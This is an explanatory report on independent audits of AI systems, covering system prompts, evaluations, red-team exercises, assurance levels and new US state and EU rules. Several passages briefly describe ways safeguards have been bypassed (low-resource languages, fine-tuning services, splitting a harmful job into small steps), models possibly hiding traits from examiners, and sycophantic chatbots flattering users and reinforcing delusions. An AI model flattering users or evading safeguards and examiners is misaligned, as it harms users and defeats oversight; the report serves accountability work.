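# Independent audits of AI system prompts, test results and red-team exercises

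## What an independent audit of an AI system examines

A company that offers an AI chatbot writes the chatbot's instructions, runs the safety tests, and publishes its own account of the results. Customers, regulators and researchers can use the chatbot, but they usually cannot read the instructions, rerun the tests, or find out which results the company left out. One proposed remedy is an independent audit, in which a person or firm from outside the company examines the evidence, compares it with stated criteria, and reports whether the company's claims are true and its practices adequate.

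Outsiders already do some testing, but little of it would count as an audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) surveyed outside testing as of December 2025 at frontier developers, the companies whose AI models are at or near the highest current level of capability. Most testers could only send in text and read the replies, as any customer can. Developers publish a system card with each model to report its tests and safeguards, and these cards sometimes mentioned outside testers without naming them. Participation was voluntary and came mostly from a few developers. Testers typically examined a product once, and the company then went on changing it.

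### Prompts, test results and exercises

Suppose a shop selling household appliances puts a customer-service chatbot on its website. (The shop and its numbers below are invented.) The shop rents the underlying AI model from a developer and sets it up for its own purposes. An auditor could examine the chatbot's system prompt, its evaluation results, and the red-team exercises and drills the shop has run.

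The system prompt is the set of instructions a model receives before the user's first message. It applies to every conversation, and users usually cannot see it. A shop's prompt might tell the model to answer only questions about the shop's products, accept returns within 30 days, give the safety line's number at once if a customer reports smoke, and not bring up the free repair scheme unless the customer asks. An auditor would approve of the instruction about smoke and object to the one about repairs.

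Real prompts also mix good and bad instructions. In *AISPA*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) sorted 3,249 instructions from the prompts of 88 commercial products by whether they protected users or worked against them. Roughly 40% of the products had at least one instruction that worked against users. One prompt said "NEVER lie or make things up"; another said "NEVER say you are an AI language model or an assistant." Auditors would also look for missing instructions. In one case, a customer-service chatbot made up a refund policy, and a tribunal in British Columbia found that the company "did not take reasonable care to ensure the chatbot was accurate". Lin and colleagues think better instructions could have reduced the harm. They may be right, though they acknowledge that such failures can have several causes. They also accept that companies have a partly legitimate reason to keep prompts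 secret, since attackers can exploit them and rivals can copy them.

An evaluation is a planned test of what a model can do or tends to do, and it usually produces a score or a rate. Before launch, the shop writes 400 customer questions about returns, finds that the chatbot answers 388 correctly, and advertises it as "97% accurate". That could be true and still mislead. The shop may have run the test five times and published the best run. The 400 questions may not have included any from an angry customer insisting that the return period is 60 days. Or the shop may have rewritten the system prompt the week after the test, so that the 97% applies to a version no longer in use. To check for these problems, an auditor needs more than the score. Brundage and colleagues list the test questions, the scoring rules and the logs of the model's outputs among the things a company may have to hand over,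 and they want auditors to confirm that the system tested matches the one in use.

A red-team exercise is an organised attempt to make a system fail or cause harm, so that its owner finds the weaknesses before anyone else does. The shop gives six people a week to get the chatbot to promise an impossible refund or describe a recalled heater as safe, and they succeed eleven times. That count is hard to interpret because the attackers had no fixed list of questions, and a more skilful team might have succeeded fifty times. An auditor would therefore check who the attackers were, how long they had, what they could see and whether the shop fixed the eleven faults.

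A drill is a rehearsal of how staff and safeguards respond to an incident. For example, one Saturday evening the shop's manager announces, as an exercise, that the chatbot has been describing the recalled heater as safe since noon. The staff have to switch the chatbot off, use the logs to identify which customers received the bad advice, and call them. This takes four hours, mainly because the only employee with the password is on a plane, a problem that questioning the chatbot could not have revealed.

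### Evaluation, verification and audit

An audit can involve evaluation, such as sending the shop's chatbot 400 fresh questions and counting the right answers. It can also involve verification, which means confirming or refuting a particular claim, such as by checking the shop's logs to see whether the advertised 97% is correct. The audit ends in a conclusion measured against stated criteria.

Verification alone is weak because the company chooses what to claim. Brundage and colleagues give the example "we thought about safety before deploying this system", which would pass any check without informing customers. They therefore want auditors to judge companies against outside standards as well. Goodman's (2024) *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report*, written for the telecommunications agency of the US Commerce Department, counts both kinds of assessment as audits, but only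 if they are independent.

The term "audit" has no settled meaning. *Pragmatic auditing* (2024) points out that in the vocabulary of ISO, the international standards body, auditors assess processes and evaluators assess products. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) uses "audit" for examining the technology and "assurance" for examining both the technology and the company's processes, partly because "audit" sounds punitive. Two documents titled "AI audit" may therefore have almost nothing in common, because one may cover a chatbot's answers and the other the company's paperwork.

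People also classify checks by who carries them out. In a first-party check, a company examines its own product. In a second-party check, a customer or someone the customer hires examines it. For example, a shop might try out a developer's model before signing a contract. In a third-party check, the examiner is independent of both the company and its customers.

Papers differ on whether an auditor paid by the company counts as a third party. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) describes third-party auditors as ostensibly independent parties engaged for the job, but notes that being paid may disqualify a contractor as external oversight. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) is stricter. It calls anyone the company hires an "external" auditor and reserves "third party" for those it has not hired, such as regulators, journalists and non-profits. The distinction matters because an auditor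 who hopes for next year's contract may not report bad news.

### The steps of an audit

An audit starts by defining its scope: which system and version it covers, which risks it examines, and what the auditor will leave out and why. The shop, for example, would probably prefer an audit that covers only its answers about returns. Brundage and colleagues warn that a narrow scope lets a company technically keep its commitments without fulfilling their purpose, and they want auditors to be free to widen the scope when they find something unexpected.

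The auditor next needs criteria, which can come from the law, an industry standard or the company's own promises. For the shop, one criterion might be that no more than one answer in a hundred misstates the return period. Ideally, the auditor writes down the questions, measurements and pass mark before seeing any results (called pre-registration), because someone who has already seen the results can easily choose a pass mark that fits them. Frontier AI does not yet have a detailed, universally accepted set of criteria.

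The auditor also needs access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. White-box access adds the model's internal workings, such as its weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model responds. Grey-box access lies in between and may include the reasoning that some models write out before they answer. Access to documents and staff is separate from access to the model. The shop could show an auditor its system prompt, test logs and incident records, but it could not give access to the model's internal workings, because the developer holds the model. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of a company like the shop is fully credible only if somebody has also audited the underlying model. If a company refuses access without a good reason, they say the auditor should draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do.

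Once access is agreed, the auditor gathers evidence by running new tests, repeating the company's old ones, reading logs and interviewing staff, and keeps records detailed enough for another auditor to repeat the work. The auditor should give the conclusion an assurance level, which states how much confidence it deserves given the access and checks it is based on. An auditor who has read six months of the shop chatbot's logs can conclude much more than one who has only typed questions into it. Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels and consider the top two out of reach for now. At the highest level, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company.

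The auditor's report sets out the scope, assurance level, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. The company can correct factual errors before the report is final. Brundage and colleagues favour giving the full text to the board and, in some cases, the regulator, and giving the public a summary that the auditor has certified as fair.

The last part is follow-up, in which somebody has to fix the faults and somebody has to check the fixes. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) lists corrective action among the things an audit system must define, along with scope, access, criteria and reporting. Follow-up also means noticing when the audit's conclusion is out of date. The shop can rewrite its system prompt in an afternoon, and the audit then no longer covers the prompt in use.

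### What an audit adds to accountability

Accountability requires that someone answer for a claim, that someone else be able to check it, and that a failed check have a consequence. If a shop advertises that its AI system is 97% accurate, a named manager answers for the figure and an auditor checks it. If the true figure is 80%, a regulator fines the shop, a court orders it to compensate customers, or the customers leave.

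Other writers divide the chain slightly differently. Goodman begins with information (disclosures, documentation and access), which supports independent evaluations, which in turn feed into liability, regulation and market pressure. *Towards a Responsible AI Metrics Catalogue* (2023) calls the parts responsibility, auditability and redress. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, goes back to Magna Carta, the 1215 charter that constrained the king of England. The barons elected twenty-five of their number, any four of whom could bring a complaint to the king and claim redress. If he refused, the twenty-five could use force. Unlike the others, Kun's version includes a stage of discussion between the two sides, but he maintains that there is no accountability without a sanction.

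An audit can check a claim, but the auditor cannot appoint the manager who answers for it and usually has no power to punish anybody. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, reviewed audits by regulators, law firms, journalists, academics and others, and found that only a subset led to the accountability the auditors wanted. People can also be held responsible and punished without an audit. Lin and colleagues describe a Shanghai court that sent two developers to prison for writing system prompts that bypassed the ethical limits of their AI companion app. The court decided who was answerable and imposed the penalty. But much of the reason people want audits is to catch problems before an app reaches its users, which the court could not do.

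### Sycophancy, and the three positions

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate users at the expense of accuracy or their interests, and it is especially hard for auditors to test for. For example, when a customer writes that the heater is surely fine next to the curtains, a sycophantic chatbot agrees. OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 because the update was sycophantic.

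There are roughly three positions on audits. The first is that specialist firms should carry them out with deep but confidential access. Brundage and colleagues argue for this at frontier developers, and Lin and colleagues make a similar proposal for system prompts, which companies would submit to reviewers in private before launch. Lawmakers have begun to move in this direction. California has created a framework for independent verification organisations, and Illinois has ordered an audit of AI developers, although according to *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Bramwell, 2026), the profession needed to carry it out does not exist.

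Supporters of the second position want testing that companies do not control. For example, 42 attorneys general pressed AI companies for safeguards in a December 2025 letter. According to Storyboard18, these included letting outsiders such as academics and civil society groups test systems before release without retaliation and publish their findings without the company's prior approval.

The third position is that governments should not rely much on audits. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, wrote in 2023 that audits "should not be the primary policy response to harmful AI", a line the Center for American Progress (2023) quoted in its comments to the US government. The institute objected that audits leave the power of the large technology companies intact. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, from the Center for Democracy and Technology, takes a milder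 view. It supports outside assessment in principle but warns that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than people.

Supporters of confidential audits and supporters of uncontrolled testing disagree mainly over who picks the auditor, who pays, and how much the public gets to see. Critics of both question whether a failed audit changes anything. These disagreements are partly about values, but much depends on factual questions: how well a system prompt predicts a chatbot's behaviour, whether outsiders can trust test results that a company selected, how much evidence a red team's failure to break a system provides, whether anyone can set a defensible pass mark for sycophancy, whether a model can hide a trait from its examiners, and whether existing audit regimes have improved companies' behaviour.

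## The case for audits by specialist firms with confidential access

Suppose an AI developer announces that its new model cannot help anyone build a biological weapon. To prove this, the developer would have to publish its test questions and the model's answers, some of which might help someone build such a weapon. If it publishes only the conclusion, readers have to take its word. Brundage and colleagues think a few outside experts should read the evidence in confidence and publish their conclusions. Financial auditing already works this way. An accountant examines a company's books and writes an opinion for shareholders, who never see most of the books themselves.

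Even if a developer published everything, most customers could not tell whether its testers had tried hard enough to get dangerous answers out of the model. They could not find out by testing the product themselves either, because a developer may keep its most dangerous models for internal use or give selected customers a version with fewer safeguards.

The developer's own testers have the access and the expertise, but they work for a company that also wants to release the model on time. Brundage and colleagues worry about managers pressing a safety team to narrow its tests or sign off early, and about close-knit teams talking themselves out of their doubts. Their best direct evidence that outsiders help is that two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested models before release and found safety problems, which the developers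 then fixed. This is encouraging, but it is evidence about government testers, not firms that the developer pays.

Brundage and colleagues want private firms to do most of the auditing. Governments have trouble hiring and keeping people who can inspect a frontier model, and a state that both regulated AI and audited it would hold a lot of power over the industry. In their scheme, governments would set minimum requirements for auditors, supervise them, and punish negligent ones.

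Brundage and colleagues also make a commercial argument. A hospital that wants to buy an AI system usually cannot assess the model itself, and a careless developer can make the same safety claims as a careful one for much less money. A credible audit would let the hospital tell them apart and give insurers a basis for setting prices. But if audits are voluntary, only the careful developers pay for them. Brundage and colleagues therefore want governments to start by requiring audits of the AI they buy, especially for health and defence, and they discuss a general legal requirement without settling on one. Several of the authors work for organisations that test AI systems or certify products, such as METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, so they know the work well, but their employers could also profit from it.

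### Four kinds of risk, and the whole company

The audits would cover four kinds of risk. Intentional misuse means using a model to do harm, such as committing fraud or attacking a computer network. Unintended behaviour means the model doing damage that nobody asked for, such as permanently deleting a user's files. Information security covers theft of the model or of customers' data, and tampering with either. What Brundage and colleagues call emergent social phenomena are harms that arise from people's interactions with chatbots, including emotional dependence, AI-induced psychosis and self-harm assisted by a chatbot.

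Sycophancy would fall under the last category when a chatbot encourages a lonely user's delusions. It could also count as unintended behaviour, as with the shop chatbot's bad advice about the heater.

To check the list of four categories, Brundage and colleagues reviewed the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public record of harms involving AI. The categories covered every incident except those that caused little harm and those that did not involve frontier AI, such as self-driving car accidents.

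This is weak evidence that the list is complete, since the categories are broad and a database of past incidents cannot contain harms that have not happened yet. The list also leaves out slow changes to society, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI.

Existing rules cover the categories unevenly. In Brundage and colleagues' comparison, the California and New York laws on frontier AI leave out emergent social phenomena, while developers' policies and the EU's code of practice partly cover them.

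Brundage and colleagues care more about auditing the whole company than about auditing any one model, because an auditor who examines only the model can miss risks elsewhere in the company. The flagship chatbot might be well controlled while the company's engineers use an internal model with wider permissions that nobody has checked. The company might also add a web-browsing tool or loosen a filter the week after the audit without changing the model. Parts that are safe separately can be unsafe together. For example, a model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may still help carry it out if software splits the job into many small steps. A company may also protect its public product well but secure its stored model weights poorly, and a thief who copies the weights gets the model without the safeguards. At least two frontier developers have already had AI research secrets stolen.

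An auditor of the whole company would therefore look at its computing hardware and its management as well as its models. Training a large model takes a great deal of computing power, so a company that cannot account for a large share of its chips' working time may have trained something it has not told the auditor about, or may not know what its staff are doing. To assess management, the auditor would find out who can delay a release, who wrote the safety documents, and what those people stood to gain.

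### What an auditor can conclude at each level

An audit this thorough is not possible yet, so Brundage and colleagues' four assurance levels start with a much smaller one. The costs below are their rough estimates.

| Level | Length and cost | What the auditor gets | What the auditor takes on trust | Feasibility, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Prompts and replies from several versions of one system, including the model's written reasoning; some internal documents; signed statements from the company | Most of what the company states | Possible now |
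| 2, moderate | Several months; $1 million or more | Grey-box access to key systems; samples of test logs; decision records; interviews across the company | That the samples are typical and that nobody is actively deceiving the auditor | Expected by mid-2026, with investment |
| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | White-box access to all models; any document, process or relevant employee; continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works and that at least one auditor is honest and competent | Very difficult; early 2027 at best |
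| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of this, plus tamper-evident records, hardware inspections and unannounced visits | That nobody has invented a wholly new way to cheat or broken well-studied cryptography | Not feasible; late 2027 at best |

To see the difference between levels 1 and 2, take a developer that writes in its system card, "We tested this model for cyberattack skills before release and found the risk low." (The developer and its dates are invented.)

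At level 1, the auditor has three weeks and can send prompts to several versions of the model, with the safety filters on or off. The developer hands over its test report and a signed statement that it ran the tests in February on the version it released in March. The auditor tries its own private set of hacking tasks, and the model fails nearly all of them. The auditor can then report that in three weeks it found no evidence that the model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. This supports the claim "found the risk low", but the auditor has little more than the signed statement to support the claim "we tested this model before release".

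At level 2 the auditor has several months. It reads a sample of the test logs, reruns some of the developer's tests to see whether the scores match, and interviews the engineer who filled in the release checklist. It also checks that the tested model is the one on sale by comparing the statistical patterns of their outputs. Suppose the logs show that the developer ran its tests on 20 February, retrained the model on 26 February to make it better at coding, and released the retrained version on 3 March without testing it again. The claim in the system card would then be false, perhaps only because nobody told the person who wrote it about the retraining. Level 2 should catch this kind of mistake, as well as a developer that published only its best run. It could still miss a bad result whose logs were not in the sample, or a second model that the developer never mentioned.

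Levels 3 and 4 are meant to detect what the developer has not disclosed, which is much harder. An employee can carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick, or switch off a safety feature in seconds, and an auditor would have to show that nothing like this had happened. Brundage and colleagues suggest paying bounties to whistleblowers and tracking how the company uses its computing power, so that a hidden training run would leave a gap in the records. They also hope to use zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method that would let a company prove a statement about its model without revealing the model, but these still take too much computing power to be practical at this scale. Level 4 borrows from arms control, and Brundage and colleagues envisage using it, for example, to check an agreement between the United States and China.

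For now, the paper recommends level 1 for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. It counts METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its Claude models among the first level 1 audits.

The case for audits starts from reasons not to take companies at their word, but in the audits now available, level 1 auditors mostly do so and level 2 auditors assume that companies are not lying. These audits are still worth having if most false safety claims come from haste and confusion, which seems likely, though nobody has measured it. A signed statement to an auditor also creates a record that a prosecutor or a customer's lawyer can use later. However, someone who already believes that a particular developer is lying should not find a level 2 audit very reassuring.

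### Keeping auditors competent and independent

Almost anyone can call themselves an AI auditor, so Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme. Auditors would earn a basic qualification in AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and could add specialisms such as cybersecurity or biosecurity. Few organisations have all the necessary skills, so a lead auditor would hire specialists and take responsibility for the whole audit. Brundage and colleagues also propose training academics, including graduate students, because the field has too few qualified people without ties to AI companies.

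The auditors would need oversight too, from a body modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron. The AI version would write standards, inspect audits and withdraw accreditation from bad auditors. It might, for example, give a second auditor the same access as the first and compare their conclusions. Brundage and colleagues would let several governments appoint the board's members and would give many of the seats to people from outside both AI and auditing, to make it harder for one government or the industry to capture the board.

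They also want cooling-off periods, during which people who have just left an AI company may not audit it and auditors may not join a company they have just audited. A strict version would exclude many of the people who understand frontier models best. As a compromise, they would accept a recent employee doing a narrow technical job on an audit that somebody else leads. Lead auditors could not own shares in the company, and everyone else on the audit would have to disclose any they own.

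Payment is the least settled part of the proposal. Auditors' fees should not depend on their conclusions, but an auditor on a fixed fee still wants next year's contract. In other fields, regulators start to worry when one client provides more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. That limit may be unworkable here because there are so few frontier developers. A firm whose only clients were six of them, all paying the same fee, would get about 17% of its fees from each. Brundage and colleagues want another way of paying auditors at level 3 and above, and called for progress on alternatives by the end of 2026. Judging how much harm results in practice when companies pay their own auditors requires evidence from existing audit regimes.

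### Protecting secrets, and retiring old findings

Developers have good reason to worry about giving auditors access. A developer whose model weights leaked could lose its lead over its competitors, and an auditor who works for several developers could carry ideas from one to another. Companies considering a merger handle a similar problem with "clean teams", people who may read the other side's secrets but take no part in decisions where those secrets would give an unfair advantage. Auditors could likewise work at the developer's offices, on monitored computers, with each person seeing only part of the material.

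The auditor also has to keep its test questions secret, because a developer that sees them can train its next model on them. Brundage and colleagues want developers to promise not to look at, keep or train on an auditor's tests without permission. They also suggest planting marked data in the tests, so that an auditor can later detect whether a model was trained on them. Software can protect both sides' secrets at once. OpenMined, which builds privacy tools, has tested a system with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute that runs the evaluation inside a sealed part of the chip, but so far only with small models not in commercial use.

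Brundage and colleagues also want stale findings to expire. Each finding would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings. If the developer changed one of them, the finding would be flagged or downgraded until someone reviewed it again. Slow-changing areas such as management would get a thorough review once or twice a year, and a new release or serious incident would trigger its own review. Software would continuously monitor the product's everyday behaviour.

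Changes to a system prompt may be harder to detect from the outside than changes to a model. Researchers are developing ways to detect when a developer has changed a model's weights, but Brundage and colleagues report little research on doing the same for system prompts. Until that is possible, the auditor would have to rely on the company to announce changes, or get direct access to its records. There is also no agreement on how large a change should invalidate a finding. If every reworded sentence did, the shop's chatbot would hardly ever have a valid audit.

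### The Illinois audit

Illinois is the first US state to require audits like these. Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) in July 2026. It requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as large, whichever is later. A developer counts as frontier if it trains a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations, and as large if it also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, including its affiliates' revenue. The shop is far below both thresholds.

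The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but the payment may not depend on the results. The Act does not require a cooling-off period or create a body to accredit auditors or inspect their work.

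Auditors get "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published. The developer may require auditors to read these materials on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying, much as Brundage and colleagues suggest. The Act does not mention running tests on the model or interviewing staff. An auditor could argue that both are necessary, but a developer could reply that "materials" means documents. An audit limited to reading documents would be weaker than level 1 in some respects.

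The auditor's report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain any important departures, and assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior people responsible have real authority. It must also describe the audit's methods, list the auditors and their conflicts of interest, and carry the lead auditor's signature. Requiring a signature may improve audits. Brundage and colleagues cite research in financial auditing that found better results when lead auditors had to sign.

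Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. It can remove trade secrets and anything whose publication would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it generally has to describe what kind of material it removed and why. The agency and the attorney general can ask for access to the report, but the developer may redact that version too. Brundage and colleagues want more access than this when a regulator needs the full text.

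The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Violations include skipping the audit, making misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and failing to follow the company's own safety framework. Private citizens cannot sue under the Act. A first fine for skipping the audit would be at most about the price of a level 2 audit, and no more than 0.2% of annual revenue even for the smallest company the law covers. The damage to a company's reputation might be a stronger deterrent.

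### What the Illinois audit tests

Under Illinois's AI safety law, the auditor checks compliance with only one section, which deals mainly with the developer's safety framework and its published reports on new models. The duty to report serious incidents within 72 hours and the whistleblower protections are in other sections. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the audit more broadly, as covering compliance with the law's obligations.

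The section requires a developer to write a safety framework, publish it and follow it. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten matters, such as deciding when a model is dangerous, protecting unreleased weights and using third parties to assess risks. The framework does not have to meet any particular standard on these matters. A developer that carefully follows an undemanding framework could therefore get a cleaner report than one that sometimes breaks a strict framework.

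The section also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. The audit would therefore cover the invented claim about cyberattack testing, at least if the claim concerned an attack large enough to count as catastrophic. An auditor who found that the developer had tested the wrong version could report it.

Catastrophic risk is narrowly defined as the risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also be doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act equivalent to murder, assault, extortion or theft; or escaping the control of its developer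 or user.

The audit would therefore almost never cover sycophancy. If a chatbot's flattery led 60 people to harm themselves over a year, the total would exceed 50 people, but these would probably count as 60 separate incidents, and flattery is not on the list. Sycophancy could be involved indirectly if a model were so eager to please that it gave a user weapons instructions, but the auditor would then be examining the instructions rather than the sycophancy.

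The operative sections do not mention system prompts either. An auditor could probably demand to see a system prompt if the developer relied on it as a safeguard, for example to make the model refuse questions about nerve agents. But the auditor would have no obvious reason to look for instructions to flatter users or keep them talking, so attorneys general worried about such instructions will not learn much from the Illinois reports.

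### Auditing standards for a field without them

The Act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In US financial auditing, "generally accepted auditing standards" are a set of rules for how auditors should work, which require them to be independent, plan the audit properly and gather enough evidence. Separate rules, called generally accepted accounting principles, determine what a correct set of accounts looks like. An auditor of AI safety can borrow the auditing standards, but nobody has written an accepted equivalent of the accounting principles, which would define an adequate bioweapons test.

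The most natural reading is that AI auditors should work as accountants do when they check non-financial claims, using the developer's own framework as the criterion. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to hold back any model that scores above 60% on a certain bioweapons test. The auditor can establish that the developer ran the test, that the model scored 52%, and that the developer then released it. But an auditor who thinks that 60% is far too high, or that the test is too easy, has no accepted standard to cite.

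Parts of a standard exist. AEF-1, published by a group of testing organisations called the AI Evaluator Forum, covers matters such as disclosure of the evaluator's identity, access and conflicts of interest. These disclosures are useful, but an evaluator could make all of them and still have run a poor test.

Borrowing assurance levels from accounting also creates a problem at the lowest level. Brundage and colleagues concede that their level 1 would not count as an audit under some other fields' standards, because it relies so heavily on what the company says. The Illinois Act does not specify an assurance level. One developer's audit could last three weeks and another's eight months, and both developers might claim to have met the requirement. If the attorney general challenged the shorter audit, a court might have to decide what the Act requires.

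California's lawmakers also allowed for a lack of standards in AB 1405, which requires auditors to follow widely recognised industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available" (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). The California Chamber of Commerce had opposed the bill as premature because such standards were lacking, according to Citizen Portal's summary of a hearing. The Chamber had a point, but standards may never appear if everyone waits for them before doing any audits. Illinois auditors have until 2028 to build up the expertise, roughly a year and a half according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

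### California, Virginia, New York and the EU

Two California laws signed in September 2026 govern who may audit AI, but neither requires developers to have an audit, which is roughly the opposite of Illinois's approach.

SB 813 (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026) requires a state agency to decide by 2028 how it will designate "independent verification organizations", meaning auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency must also decide when to suspend or remove them, for instance over conflicts of interest or cybersecurity lapses. The company under assessment may pay them at market rates, provided the payment does not depend on the result. If someone later sues the company over harm from its AI, a court may consider an audit but cannot treat it as conclusive. This limit seems sensible, since Brundage and colleagues warn against giving companies broad legal protection in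 exchange for shallow audits.

SB 813 extends beyond frontier developers and catastrophic risk. The shop could choose to hire a designated organisation to check its chatbot for sycophancy, if it found one with the expertise.

AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors may sell or carry out audits of the controls a company needs to comply with California law. They may not audit their own work or assign anyone to an audit who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the auditee with material responsibility for what the audit covers. The final law bars auditors from seeking or accepting a job with the auditee only while they are working on the audit, whereas an earlier version of the bill would have barred them from taking one for 12 months afterward. Audit reports must list what the auditor could not assess and any important gaps in access. Licensed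 accountants can meet many of these requirements by following their own profession's rules. The agency can remove an auditor for misconduct and refer the case to the attorney general, so California will have a modest version of the overseer that Illinois lacks.

Virginia has so far only ordered a study. HB 797, printed in the Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Uncodified Acts* (2026), requires a legislative commission to examine whether the state should set up a framework for independent verification organisations, whether it should license them, and whether measurable indicators of AI risk exist. The commission's report was due on 1 November 2026. Fathom (2026), an organisation that promotes the idea, announced that Virginia had become the first state to advance it through legislation. This is accurate if ordering a study counts as advancing the idea.

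New York's RAISE Act requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but it does not require an independent audit. *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Latham & Watkins, finds no equivalent of the Illinois audit in New York or California. According to MultiState, advocates pushed unsuccessfully for one in both states. A developer covered by the New York law can therefore publish a detailed framework that no one outside the company has checked.

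The EU relies on both outside testers and a regulator with its own powers. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers that sign its safety chapter agree to have independent external evaluators test their most capable models for severe risks. Exceptions include cases where a model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or where the developer has looked for qualified evaluators and found none. The evaluators' job is limited to testing the model and does not include checking whether the company's claims are true and its management sound.

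Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has also been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and restrict the model's sale. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for refusing access to the model.

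## The case for testing that companies do not control

Under the Illinois Act, a developer will choose its own auditor, pay the fee and hand over the documents. Supporters of testing that companies do not control think this gives the developer too much influence even if every auditor is honest. Suppose five honest firms offer to audit a shop's chatbot for sycophancy, and some use harder tests than others. The shop asks each firm about its methods and hires the one with the easiest test. Nobody has lied, and the fee does not depend on the result, but customers get the most lenient of five possible opinions.

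Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, describe a similar problem with the programmes through which AI companies give outside researchers access. They test AI systems themselves and report "a strong impression" that knowing somebody at OpenAI helps an applicant get in. That impression comes from informal conversations with colleagues, so it is better evidence of what researchers believe than of how OpenAI chooses applicants. Still, a researcher who believes it has a reason not to embarrass OpenAI.

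Outsiders also ask questions that a company has not thought of, or would rather not pay someone to answer. Longpre and colleagues cite researchers who bypassed models' safeguards by writing in languages with little training data, and others who removed the safeguards through the developer's own service for customising models.

Independent researchers study what interests them, so they are much more likely to test ChatGPT than a chatbot that sells heaters, and nobody can make them repeat the test next year. This is one reason supporters of testing that companies do not control also want regulators involved.

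### The letter from 42 attorneys general

Forty-two attorneys general from US states and territories (2025) wrote to 13 AI companies on 9 December. Attorneys general are their states' chief lawyers, and most enforce consumer protection law. Both Republicans and Democrats signed, but the list of signatories published by Inside Investigator does not include Texas or California, where 11 of the 13 companies have their addresses.

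The attorneys general define sycophancy as a model single-mindedly pursuing human approval, for example by flattering users, feeding their anger or encouraging rash decisions "in ways that were not intended". Because of that last phrase, the maker of a companion app that flatters people on purpose might argue that its product falls outside the definition.

They define a delusional output as one that is false or likely to mislead the user, including one in which the chatbot presents itself as human. This definition is so broad that it covers the shop's chatbot getting the return period wrong, and no auditor could certify that a chatbot never produces a delusional output.

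The attorneys general cite reports linking chatbots to suicides, a murder, poisonings and hospital admissions for psychosis. In one conversation, a chatbot reassured a user that "Crazy people don't ask 'Am I crazy'". The attorneys general partly blame reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers people rate highly. People often like being agreed with, so a model trained too heavily on their ratings can learn to agree with them when they are wrong.

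Under the eighth of the letter's 16 demands, companies should submit their models to independent third-party audits that state and federal regulators can review, and regularly assess their products' effects on child safety, sharing the assessments with auditors and regulators. They should also let independent third parties, such as academics and civil society groups, evaluate systems before release "without retaliation" and publish the findings "without prior approval from the company".

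The attorneys general demanded audits but did not specify who should choose or pay the auditor, when the audit should take place, or whether the report should be public. A company could hire the most lenient firm it can find, show the report only to regulators, and still comply.

The demand for outside evaluation takes more control away from the company, because the company cannot stop the evaluators from publishing their findings. But the attorneys general did not specify how much access the evaluators would get or who would choose them. If the company chooses, it can pick evaluators who are friendly to it.

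### Replies, subpoenas and lawsuits

The state attorneys general asked the companies to commit to the changes by 16 January 2026. *Tech Companies Should Curb ‘Sycophantic and Delusional’ AI Outputs, Attorneys General Say* (Friedman, 2025) reports that in the first few days OpenAI was reviewing the letter, Microsoft declined to comment, and Google and Character Technologies did not respond. None of the 13 companies appears to have published a formal reply since.

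The letter did not oblige them to, but it warned that companies without adequate safeguards might be breaking existing laws, such as those against defective products and deceptive practices. The states have since begun to use their legal powers. In June 2026 a coalition of 42 attorneys general, led by New York's, served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for documents. The subjects included sycophancy, advertising and how the company keeps users engaged, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI hit with sweeping probe from massive coalition*. AP's *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026) reported that OpenAI promised to respond "constructively".

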